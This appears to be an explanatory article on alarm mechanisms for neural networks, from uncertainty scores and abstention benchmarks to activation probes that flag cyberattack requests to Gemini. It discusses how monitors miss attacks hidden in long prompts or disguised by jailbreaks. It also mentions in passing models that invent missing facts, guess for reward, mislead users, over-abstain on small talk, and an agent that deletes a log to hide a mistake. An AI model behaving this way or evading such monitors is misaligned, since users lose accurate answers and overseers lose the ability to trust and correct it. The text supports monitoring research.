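# Exception mechanisms for neural networks: how a model could signal that something has gone wrong

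## What is an exception in software, and what would match it in a neural network?

In software, an exception is a signal that normal execution cannot continue. It transfers control to a handler, code that a programmer wrote to deal with the failure. Most modern programming languages have some form of exception, so that a missing file or an impossible calculation stops or diverts the program before later code uses a wrong result.

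A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and self-driving cars, has no equivalent of a software exception. It is a long chain of arithmetic whose settings come from training on examples, and it returns an output for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. Researchers have proposed ways to fill this gap, from estimating a model's uncertainty to adding separate classifiers that interrupt its answers. Most of these methods copy only part of what a software exception does, so this section first explains how exceptions work in software.

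### How a program raises an exception

Here is a short program in the language Python that prints an average.

```python
def average(total, count):
    return total / count

def report(total, count):
    try:
        print(average(total, count))
    except ZeroDivisionError:
        print("no data yet")
```

Suppose the count is zero. Division can end normally only if the divisor is not zero, and a condition like this is called a precondition. Python checks the precondition, finds it violated, and creates an exception of type `ZeroDivisionError`. `average` contains no code for this case, so Python stops running it before it returns a number. Control then moves up the call stack, which is the list of functions waiting for another function to finish. The next function on the stack, `report`, called `average` inside a `try` block with a handler for this type of exception. The handler prints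 "no data yet" and the program continues from there.

A handler for missing files would not have matched, and Python would have kept searching further up. If no handler matches, the program stops with an error message, according to Python's *Errors and Exceptions*.

`average` can detect a zero count but has no information about what a zero count means in a given program. It might call for a blank space on a web page or a loud noise in a hospital monitor. Only the caller has the context to choose the right response, so detection and decision happen in separate functions.

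Before exceptions became common, programmers mostly used error codes, and C programmers still do. A function returns a special value such as −1 to mark a failure, and the caller is supposed to check for it, but nothing forces it to. A caller that skips the check goes on calculating with −1 as if it were data. With exceptions, the program stops if the programmer forgets to handle the failure, and ignoring the failure requires extra code.

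Languages also differ in what happens to the interrupted work. Python uses termination, so the call to `average` has already ended by the time the handler runs. Under resumption, which Common Lisp and Smalltalk allow, the handler can repair the problem and let the computation continue from where it stopped, for instance once a missing file has been found. The designers of C++ debated the choice from 1989 to 1991 and settled on termination. Part of their evidence came from Cedar/Mesa, a half-million-line system at Xerox whose developers liked resumption. After ten years only one use of it remained, and they removed that one too. When an alarm goes off halfway through a chatbot's answer, the chatbot's developer faces a similar choice between ending the answer and correcting something so that it can continue.

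### Arithmetic that fails and carries on

A processor's arithmetic exceptions fall between full exceptions and error codes that a program can ignore. IEEE 754, the standard that governs how nearly all computers handle numbers with a fractional part, defines five: invalid operations, division by zero, overflow, underflow and inexact results. William Kahan, who led the design of the standard, defined an arithmetic exception as an operation that has "no result that would be acceptable universally", as quoted in Oracle's documentation.

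The standard allows two responses. By default, the processor records the exception in a status word, substitutes a default value and continues, according to the GNU documentation on floating-point errors. In Oracle's example, dividing zero by zero sets the "invalid operation" flag and returns NaN ("not a number"). If the programmer enables a trap instead, the same division sends the program a signal, which terminates it unless the programmer has arranged otherwise. So the same event can be an exception in the full sense or only a flag that the program can ignore, depending on the setting.

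Neural networks mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs). NVIDIA's GPUs do not support trap handlers and have no status flag for overflow, underflow or inexact results, according to the company's white paper on their arithmetic. Li, Laguna and colleagues (2023) built a software tool, described in *Design and Evaluation of GPU-FPX*, to find the exceptions that the hardware does not report. They ran it on 151 widely used GPU programs and found 26 serious, previously unreported exceptions.

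They also describe how a NaN can disappear, which is more worrying. Any test of the form "is A less than B" is false if A or B is NaN, so the program takes the "otherwise" branch and may return an ordinary-looking number. They cite a routine in LAPACK, a standard library for linear algebra, that can take a matrix containing NaNs and return a solution without any. AMD's GPUs support hardware traps, so the lack of them on other GPUs is a design decision and not a necessary limit of parallel computing.

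Better hardware would not solve the larger problem, though. When a language model invents a court case, every number it computes is valid.

### Why a neural network fails silently

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by parameters, which are numbers set during training, and mixes in information from other tokens. An activation is the vector the network computes for a given token at a given layer. Several of the proposed alarms read activations because they hold whatever information the network has computed about the text so far.

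The last step turns the final activation into one score *z* for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Software around the model picks the next token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Image classifiers commonly output probabilities too, but for categories instead of tokens.

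Exponentials are always positive, and dividing them by their sum makes the results add up to one, so any finite scores give a valid set of probabilities. A classifier whose only categories are cat and dog therefore can't output "neither", even for a chest X-ray. If its scores for the X-ray are 4 and 1, the output is 95% cat and 5% dog.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives a driving example in which a vision system labels every pixel of a street scene from a fixed list of categories that doesn't include dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the system can't label it correctly. A designer could add a "none of these" category, but the network would compute its score the same way as the others and could get it just as wrong.

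The deeper reason a network signals no error is that nobody wrote down what it requires. According to Ferreira and colleagues, machine-learning models lack a well-defined specification because they learn from examples and the limits of their competence stay vague. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023) compares a layer's activations to a program's state and the network's parameters to a compiled binary. But a programmer writes source code and then compiles it, whereas training goes straight from an objective to the parameters, so a trained network has no line of source code where an ordinary precondition check would go.

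Networks of artificial neurons can support exceptions. *NeuroCERIL* (2022), a system for teaching robots by imitation, runs a small programming language on such a network, and that language includes `try` expressions. One region of the network serves as an exception stack, where the system saves its state before attempting something that might fail. If a robot observes an action missing from its knowledge base, the lookup raises an exception and the program skips the step that depended on it. This works because people wrote the program that the neurons execute, including the conditions it checks. The method does not apply to the networks behind chatbots, because their behaviour comes from training.

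### Four parts of a substitute

An exception mechanism for a trained network needs four parts. A detector computes a score meant to rise when something is wrong. A threshold sets the score above which the detector raises an alarm. A signal carries the alarm to a handler, ideally with some detail about the cause. The handler might then block the answer, switch to another model, pause, roll back what the system has done, or call in a person.

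Suppose a small classifier reads the requests that reach a chatbot and gives one of them a score of 0.93 for signs of weapons work. The threshold is 0.9, so an alarm goes to the server, which refuses the request. A detector with a threshold and one fixed consequence, as here, is a tripwire. (The software around a model, such as an agent that opens files or calls other programs, raises ordinary exceptions as well, and these come up again under what should happen after an alarm.)

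Three of the parts have a direct counterpart in the Python program. The threshold has none, since a count is either zero or not.

Research has covered the four unevenly. Ferreira and colleagues define a safety monitor as a component that both checks for a violation and triggers a corrective action, and they complain that most studies address only the checking. This criticism seems fair, since a detector whose alarm nothing receives is like an error code that no program reads.

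They also sort monitors by where they sit, and tripwires can be divided the same way. An internal tripwire is part of the model, such as a trained tendency to break off its own harmful output. An external tripwire is a separate component that may read the model's input, output or activations. A probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the activations, is still external because engineers can retrain or replace it without changing the model. Later training that changes the model can also change an internal tripwire.

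### Wrong in both directions

The analogy with software does not hold for the detector. Python tests explicitly and exactly for a zero divisor, whereas a neural detector makes a statistical estimate and can miss real failures or raise false alarms.

Some safety checks for robots can be written as explicit rules, but others need machine learning. Ferreira and colleagues describe a factory robot that must not collide with a person. Engineers can turn that goal into a sensor check that compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle detected by its laser. This is close to an ordinary precondition. It is harder to write a check for a car that should stop for pedestrians but only slow down for other vehicles, because a laser cannot tell the two apart, and nobody can write a rule over raw camera pixels that defines "pedestrian". The check therefore needs its own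 machine learning model, which will also make errors.

Ferreira and colleagues would judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it catches. They warn against aiming instead to detect inputs that don't resemble the training data, since these are often harmless and familiar inputs can still produce errors.

Because a detector errs both ways, no single figure describes it. Take a made-up detector that screens 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

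| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that set off an alarm, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, 99 of 9,900, or 1%. The flag rate is the share of all cases that set off an alarm, 189 of 10,000, or about 1.9%, and it approaches the false positive rate as harmful cases get rarer. Precision is the share of alarms set off by harmful cases, 90 of 189, or about 48%.

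When only about one request in a hundred is harmful, a detector that catches nine harmful requests in ten and flags one harmless request in a hundred still raises more false alarms than true ones. Accuracy is nearly useless here, because this detector classifies about 98.9% of requests correctly, and one that never raised an alarm would classify about 99% correctly. The section on how many false alarms a deployment can tolerate covers the arithmetic of rare events.

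All four rates depend on the threshold. Raising it cuts false alarms but misses more real failures. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. For example, if a detector scores three harmful cases at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two harmless ones at 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

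A detector can have a high AUROC and still be a poor alarm. If it ranks 1% of harmless requests above every harmful one and the other 99% below, its AUROC is 0.99. But any threshold low enough to catch a single harmful request also flags that 1% of harmless requests, which means at least 99 false alarms on the traffic in the table.

### Early proposals

Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, argued that AI systems should warn users when a task falls outside their "domain of applicability", the range of inputs on which a model makes good predictions. Chemists who predict the properties of molecules already had methods for mapping that range, and Elton wanted them in general use. Elton reasoned that deep networks only interpolate between training examples, so their answers deserve little trust beyond the training data.

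Elton suggests recording the activation that every training example produces at a chosen layer, then taking the convex hull of these points, which in two dimensions is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around them. The system would send an alert if the activation of a new input fell on the hull or outside it.

This comes closer to a true precondition than most later proposals, since a point is either inside the hull or not and nobody has to tune a threshold. Elton reported no experiment with it, and it is likely to work poorly in high dimensions. Suppose activations have 1,000 coordinates that vary independently, and the training set has 1,000 examples. A new, ordinary example has about an 86% chance of having at least one coordinate higher or lower than all the training values, which would put it outside the hull. Nearly every alert would be false. Real activations have correlated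 coordinates and real training sets are far larger. Both should reduce the number of false alerts, but only experiments can show by how much. The check would also miss errors on inputs inside the hull.

A year later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) described more of the mechanism. It proposed that anomaly detectors warn the people who operate an AI system, much as instruments do in a nuclear power plant. For malicious use, a detector would trigger a fail-safe policy and also flag the case for human attention. The detection is the signal, and the policy and the human are its two handlers. The paper called for high recall with few false alarms, because operators who see too many false alarms stop reacting to them. It also reported that the detectors of the time for large-scale images could not reliably recognise previously unseen random noise as anomalous.

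There is no agreed design for an exception mechanism in neural networks. Ferreira and colleagues found safety monitors in the literature called safety kernels, safety bags and emergency layers, among other names. Designers disagree about whether an alarm should respond to strange inputs, wrong answers or harmful requests, and about whether it belongs inside the model or beside it. Neural networks have no standard for alarms comparable to the C++ standard, which let a committee define what an exception means for every C++ program.

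## Can a model's own uncertainty raise the alarm?

A classifier's output already contains a possible alarm score: the probability it assigns to its top category. A program could accept an answer at 98% and pass the case to a person at 40%. The score requires no extra computation and no examples of past failures. Language models need a more elaborate version because they can express one answer in many ways, but a program can still treat their uncertainty as a sign of error.

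### The highest probability as a score

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested the simplest version. Their score is the largest of the softmax probabilities,

c(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ(x),

and they measured how well it separates a network's right answers from its wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.97 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten categories, and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. A wrong answer therefore usually has a lower top probability than a right one.

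The probability itself is a poor guide, though. The digit classifier gave its wrong answers an average probability of 86%, and it gave images of random noise 91%. A model is calibrated if the answers to which it gives 80% are right about 80% of the time, and this one was far from calibrated on noise. An alarm can work without calibration, since an engineer can set the threshold where it best separates right answers from wrong ones on test data. But that threshold may fail on other data. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a network that labels parts of speech in newspaper text on weblogs, its average top probability was 93%, and the AUROC for telling the weblogs from the newspapers was only 0.61.

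In selective prediction, the model answers if the score c(x) is at or above the threshold and abstains otherwise. This trades coverage, the share of questions answered, against the error rate on those answers. Suppose a classifier would get 800 of 1,000 questions right if it answered them all.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong answers given | Error rate on answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
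| 0.7 | 800 | 96 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 500 | 25 | 5% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier withholds 500 answers, of which 175 are wrong and 325 are right. That gives a detection rate of 87.5% and a false positive rate of about 41%. The AUROC implied by the table is roughly 0.79. Whether this performance is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and who handles the withheld cases. A hospital might accept it if a radiologist is on duty to review them.

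### Overconfidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a common type of network, confidence rises as inputs get stranger.

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. For inputs that turn the same units on, the network is a linear function plus a constant. The on-off patterns divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. If an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, αx eventually stays in one region, where each category's score is a straight line in α. The gap between the score with the largest slope and the others then grows without limit, so softmax gives that category a probability that approaches 1. With two categories whose scores are 2α and α, the confidence is 1/(1 +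 e^(−α)), which is 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10.

The result holds for almost every direction, provided that no two categories have identical slopes in the final region. A threshold can't catch these inputs, because the model's confidence on them is near its maximum. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the scores by a constant before the softmax, only means that α has to be larger to produce the same confidence.

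The proof requires unbounded inputs, but pixel values are bounded, so Hein and colleagues also ran an experiment. They scaled up random noise until their networks reached 99.9% confidence, then clipped it to valid pixel values. On each of four image datasets, more than 98% of the clipped noise images still got over 95% confidence. The researchers then trained new networks to assign equal probability to every class on noise, including the most confidently classified point they could find near each noise image. This reduced the share of clipped images with over 95% confidence to between 0% and 3.4% on three datasets, but only to about 50% on the fourth, and the training does not guarantee low confidence.

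Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, supplied one. Their model blends the network's output with an even spread over all M categories:

p(y|x) = w(x) · p_net(y|x) + (1 − w(x)) · 1/M

The weight w(x) compares two estimates of how common inputs like x are, one fitted to the task's own data and one fitted to a broad collection of other images. Each estimate is a sum of bell curves. The curves for the other images are wider, so they always dominate far from the training data, and w(x) goes to zero there. If w(x) is 0.01 and there are ten categories, the blended confidence can't exceed 10.9%, whatever the network outputs.

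The formula also gives an upper limit on confidence for every point within a certain distance of a given image. Meinke and Hein searched such zones around 200 noise images for points that other methods would accept. On CIFAR-10, for seven of the nine other methods, every search found a point that scored as more familiar than the typical real photograph. Most of the same methods recognise ordinary noise quite well, so tests on such noise had made them look safer than they were.

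The guarantee covers noise and remote inputs, which are seldom the ones a deployed system gets wrong. When the inputs were photographs from CIFAR-10 and the network had trained on CIFAR-100, the provable method had an AUROC of 0.80, against 0.79 for the plain top probability. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) takes another route to a proof, with an extra "none of these" class that dominates the original classes far from the data. It too is a statement about distance. (Detectors that use distance directly come up under anomaly detection.)

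Language models have a different problem with confidence. The ReLU theorem does not apply to them because their attention layers are not piecewise linear, and because their inputs come from a fixed vocabulary and so cannot be scaled up as the theorem requires.

### Doubt about wording and doubt about meaning

The probability of a language model's whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital is Paris", each a third of the time. The usual measure of spread is entropy,

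H = −Σ p log p,

which comes in units called nats when the logarithm is the natural one. Over the three strings the entropy is 1.10 nats, which looks like serious doubt, yet the answers all mean the same thing. The reverse also happens. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may sometimes answer "KRAS G12C", which is right, and sometimes "KRAS G12D", which is wrong and differs by one letter.

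*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures the spread over meanings instead. The method samples ten answers to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. A second language model compares the answers in pairs, and two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, the probability of a meaning is its group's share of the ten answers.

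If the groups have 6, 3 and 1 members, the semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 ≈ 0.90 nats.

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers fall in one group and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differ in meaning. An engineer sets a threshold between these values.

Semantic entropy is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning another random draw could have produced a different answer. They tested six open models on five sets of questions, from trivia to biology to school arithmetic. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' activations to predict errors. But 0.79 is also about the AUROC of the made-up classifier in the table above, which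 withheld 325 right answers to stop 175 wrong ones.

Some false alarms come from how answers are grouped by meaning. In one example in the study, a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

Longer texts need an extra step, because two good biographies of one person may mention different facts. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a more direct version that sorts 25 new answers by whether they support a claim, contradict it or do neither. This score can't flag a claim that all 25 answers contradict, because the answers then form a single group and the entropy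 is 0.

The main obstacle to using these methods on every request is that sampling five to ten answers takes five to ten times as much compute as giving one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a statistical estimator to calculate semantic entropy with much less compute. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, removed the need for repeated sampling in everyday use. They computed semantic entropy once for a set of training questions, labelled each question high or low, and trained a probe to predict the label from the activations of a single answer. Training the probe doesn't require an answer key, and running it adds almost no compute.

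These probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. Predicting errors is harder. On kinds of questions not in their training data, the probes beat similar probes trained directly on right and wrong answers by about 0.02 to 0.11 AUROC, but did worse than full sampling. They also worked on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, so a server could reject a question with high predicted entropy without generating an answer.

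Kossen and colleagues also gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each question. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's score fell too, although its training data had no questions with passages. This suggests the probe detects something close to the model's uncertainty and not just the topic of the question.

### A built-in "can't answer" signal

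Researchers have also found something like an alarm that forms inside a model during training. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified directions in a model's activations that indicate whether it recognises a person or a film. Altering these directions could change whether the chat version of the model declined a question. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, March 2025) described the wider mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

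The researchers broke the model's activations into features, patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features strengthen or weaken which others. They asked what sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model does not recognise. When the model was continuing plain text, without a chat format, it generated a made-up answer, pickleball. In chat, it generated an apology and a statement that it could find no record of him.

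The difference comes from a group of "can't answer" features that the chat format switches on, so the model declines by default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". This is closer to a permission check than to a software exception, because the model answers only if something cancels the refusal.

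The researchers tested this account by changing the strength of the features directly. Turning up the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Turning them down in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". The researchers also examined a hallucination that occurred without intervention. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

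So the check seems to respond to whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has the particular fact. The evidence for the circuit is also incomplete. Turning up the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity to have an effect. Anthropic's researchers concluded that they had captured only part of the mechanism.

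Developers could try to make a model more cautious by strengthening such a signal directly, but the model may then also abstain when it has no reason to. The study *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) added a vector associated with abstaining to several models' activations. On three sets of questions that called for abstention, the models' abstention rates rose from between 0% and 44% to between 88% and 98%. On small talk, they rose from at most 14% to between 64% and 90%. One model replied to "Hey man, what's up?" by saying that there was no earlier conversation or context.

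### Do models abstain when they should?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of ordinary behaviour, gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as posed. Some rest on a false premise and some have no known answer. Others omit a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight when the question is how much medicine to give it at 5 milligrams per kilogram. Asking for the weight counts as abstaining.

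Results ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical cases. Model size made hardly any difference, even between the versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did worse than the ordinary models they were built from. The extra training cut abstention by 24% on average, and the drop appeared even in mathematics and science, where that training improves accuracy. The reasoning models often invented the missing fact.

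Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward is the cause. Training of this kind typically gives credit for a correct final answer. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is better than abstaining. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) gives abstention its own reward, between 0.2 and 0.8, and a sentence in the prompt indicates how much. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a reward of 0.6 for abstaining means that answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 60%, which is selective prediction with the threshold written into the prompt.

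*AbstentionBench* tested models from the generation of GPT-4o and o1, which much stronger ones have since replaced. The weakness lasted into 2026, at least in tasks for robots. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading models that process images on 6,069 pairs of a picture and an instruction for a robot. The models abstained in 41.3% of cases when the object in the instruction was missing from the scene, and in 2.6% when the instruction could have meant more than one object. More reasoning effort lowered abstention across OpenAI's GPT 5.4 models, possibly because it gives a model more room to construct a plausible plan.

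A developer can tell a model how confident it must be before it answers, but whether the model complies can depend on the wording. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instructed models to answer multiple-choice questions only if they were more than T% confident. At T = 100 no answer can qualify, so a model that follows the instruction always abstains. The researchers tried 20 wordings on Google's Gemma 3 27B, and the model abstained more than 80% of the time with only 13 of them. They used a reliable wording for their main experiment, which is reasonable for research, but a company relying on such an instruction would have to test its exact phrasing.

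Many benchmarks use questions about things that do not exist, but users mostly ask about real things, so the scores may not carry over. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that a model's behaviour on invented concepts is a reliable proxy for its behaviour on rare real ones, which suggests that these scores do carry over to some extent.

Even a correct abstention is only a sentence, and an exception handler needs a signal that a program can detect. *AbstentionBench* used another language model to judge whether a reply was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) instead looks for 17 opening tokens, such as "Unable" and "Insufficient". The graceful-failure training teaches the model to write "I don't know" in a fixed format that software can match exactly. The discussion of trained self-reports covers special tokens that serve the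 same purpose.

A model may also be uncertain without showing it in its answer. In *AbstentionBench*, the written reasoning often expressed uncertainty and then ended in a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to report it. This supports reading the alarm from a model's activations. Reading it from the written reasoning has a drawback, because precision fell when Kirichenko and colleagues gave their judge the reasoning as well as the answer.

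### Confident errors and competent harm

All of these signals measure the model's uncertainty, but many failures involve none. If a model has learned a common misconception, all ten of its sampled answers may repeat it, giving a semantic entropy of 0, the same as if all ten were correct. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not cover this case, systematic failures of reasoning, or models that mislead users in pursuit of a reward. Checking an answer against an outside source can catch some confident mistakes, because it does not depend on the model's uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues note that it adds cost and delay and may help less with errors of reasoning.

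Uncertainty can also be high when nothing is wrong. Ten suggestions for a cat's name will probably all differ in meaning, which puts their entropy near the maximum. An uncertainty alarm therefore suits questions with one right answer, and a developer has to identify those requests before switching it on.

The uncertainty signal is close to useless for harmful requests. A model that can correctly explain how to make a nerve agent will give much the same explanation ten times, and its semantic entropy falls as its chemistry improves. Likewise, when an agent has settled on a command that deletes a log to hide a mistake, each token of the command may have a probability near 1.

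## Can a probe on internal activations raise the alarm?

Uncertainty is a poor signal of harm, but a model's activations will still differ between explaining how to make a nerve agent and giving a cake recipe. A probe can detect such differences with almost no extra compute, since the model computes its activations anyway.

### Training a linear probe

Suppose a developer wants an alarm for requests to write malware. She collects a few thousand requests and labels each one 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. She runs every request through the language model once, without changing its parameters, and saves the activations from one layer, often one near the middle.

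Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, describe the usual linear version. It averages the activations of a request's tokens into a single vector z and computes

s = w · z + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The vector w holds one weight for each coordinate of z, and b is a constant. The second formula, the sigmoid, turns the score s into p, an estimated probability that the request is harmful. If z is (2, −1, 0.5), w is (1.5, 0.5, −1) and b is −0.5, then s is 1.5 and p is about 0.82. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but the calculation is the same.

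Training looks for the w and b that minimise the average of

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

over the labelled examples, where y is the label. With plain gradient descent, each example changes w by a small multiple of −(p − y)z. When a harmful request gets a p of only 0.3, p − y is −0.7, so the step adds some of that request's activation to the weights, and similar requests score higher afterwards. The developer finally sets a threshold using examples she kept out of training. At a threshold of 0.9, the request with a p of 0.82 would not set off the alarm.

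A linear probe on activations with 8,000 coordinates needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, while a language model that uses all of its 70 billion parameters on every token needs about 70 billion.

Labelling examples is the laborious part of training a probe, and researchers have tried to do without it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected single neurons by looking at the passages that activate them most and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

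A probe can also learn the wrong feature from correct labels. If the harmful examples are all short questions and the harmless ones are long chats, a probe that measures length will do very well in training, because the loss doesn't penalise it for relying on length. The mistake shows up only when the probe is used on different data, as it will be from the first day of deployment.

### From token scores to one decision

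A request may have ten tokens or a million, and the alarm needs one number. Because the probe is linear, scoring the average activation gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores:

f = (1/n) Σⱼ sⱼ

Suppose a document has 10,000 tokens. The 50 tokens that ask for malware score +4 each, and the other 9,950 are ordinary code and score −2 each. The mean is (200 − 19,900)/10,000 = −1.97, which the sigmoid turns into 0.122. A document with no malware request would get 0.119, so no sensible threshold separates the two. The maximum token score is +4, or 0.982 after the sigmoid, which would set off almost any alarm.

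But a maximum gets riskier as the text gets longer, because every additional token is another chance for a stray high score. If a harmless token has a probability q of scoring above the threshold, and tokens are independent, the chance of a false alarm on n tokens is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is one in 100,000, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a message of 100 tokens, 9.5% for 10,000 tokens and 99.99% for 900,000. Neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the real chance should rise more slowly with length, but it still rises. A good rule for combining scores has to flag a short harmful passage without flagging every odd token.

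Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared several such rules. One, which researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2025, keeps an exponential moving average of the token scores and takes its highest value:

Eⱼ = α sⱼ + (1 − α) Eⱼ₋₁

f = maxⱼ Eⱼ

With α at 0.5, each new token counts for half of the running score. In the example, the score stays near −2 until the malware request begins, then rises to 1, 2.5 and 3.25 over the next three tokens. This rule smooths very little, since a single token at +4 brings the score above zero.

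An attention probe learns which tokens should count. A small network first turns each activation into a shorter vector yⱼ, and the probe then applies two learned vectors, q for how much weight a token gets and v for what it contributes:

f = Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)(v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)

Each such pair of vectors is a head, and a probe with several heads adds up their results. The score is still an average, so length still dilutes it. For the 50 harmful tokens to pull the example above zero, each needs about 100 times the weight of an ordinary token, which means a q · y higher by about 4.6. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens the same 50 would need about 9,000 times the weight, or a difference of 9.1. A probe trained only on short prompts has had no reason to learn a gap that wide. (It is cheap to run even so. The server keeps the numerator and the denominator as two running sums and updates both with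 each token.)

MultiMax, one of the DeepMind team's own designs, drops the weights and takes the highest contribution for each head h:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Length no longer dilutes the signal, but the problem of stray tokens returns. The team's other main design is a compromise. It takes an attention-weighted average within a sliding window of w tokens, ten by default, and reports the highest window:

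v̄ₜ = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ, summed over j from t − w + 1 to t

f = maxₜ v̄ₜ

Here aⱼ is the token's attention weight and vⱼ is its contribution, v · yⱼ. If all the weights are equal, a window with one token at +4 and nine at −2 averages −1.4, and it takes four tokens at +4 to bring the average above zero. The probe therefore still flags the malware request but not a single odd token.

### The Gemini study

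DeepMind's January 2026 study looked at requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These are hard to flag because a penetration tester and a criminal may ask for nearly the same script, and both requests look a lot like everyday programming. The probes read only what users send, not what the model answers.

The training set was small, with 3,175 examples, of which 41 were attacks spread over several conversation turns. The researchers made every test set differ from it. The harmless requests used for training and testing came from different Google products. The validation set, which they used to choose thresholds, had only harmless requests unrelated to coding, while the harmless short requests in the test set were all about coding. Cybersecurity experts wrote or labelled "hard negatives", which are innocent questions that resemble attacks, such as one about how hackers got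 into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

The long prompts surrounded a request with whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the attack came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. None of the main probes was trained on prompts this long. Other test sets contained conversations that begin innocently and escalate, attacks disguised with publicly known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as narratives.

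To choose a threshold, Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of the error rates on the validation sets,

error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where eᵢ is the false positive rate on a harmless set or the share of attacks missed on a harmful one. A false positive rate on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a rate of missed attacks 5, and a false positive rate on hard negatives 2. The weights reflect how rare attacks are in real traffic, and the team could accept an occasional false alarm on a question about the Equifax breach.

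They also report this weighted error on the test sets, but their published totals match the individual rates only if a missed attack has a weight of 2, not 5. With a weight of 5, the error would rise from 2.04% to about 3.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 2.64% to about 4.2% for the probe that the team selected, so Flash would still have the lower error.

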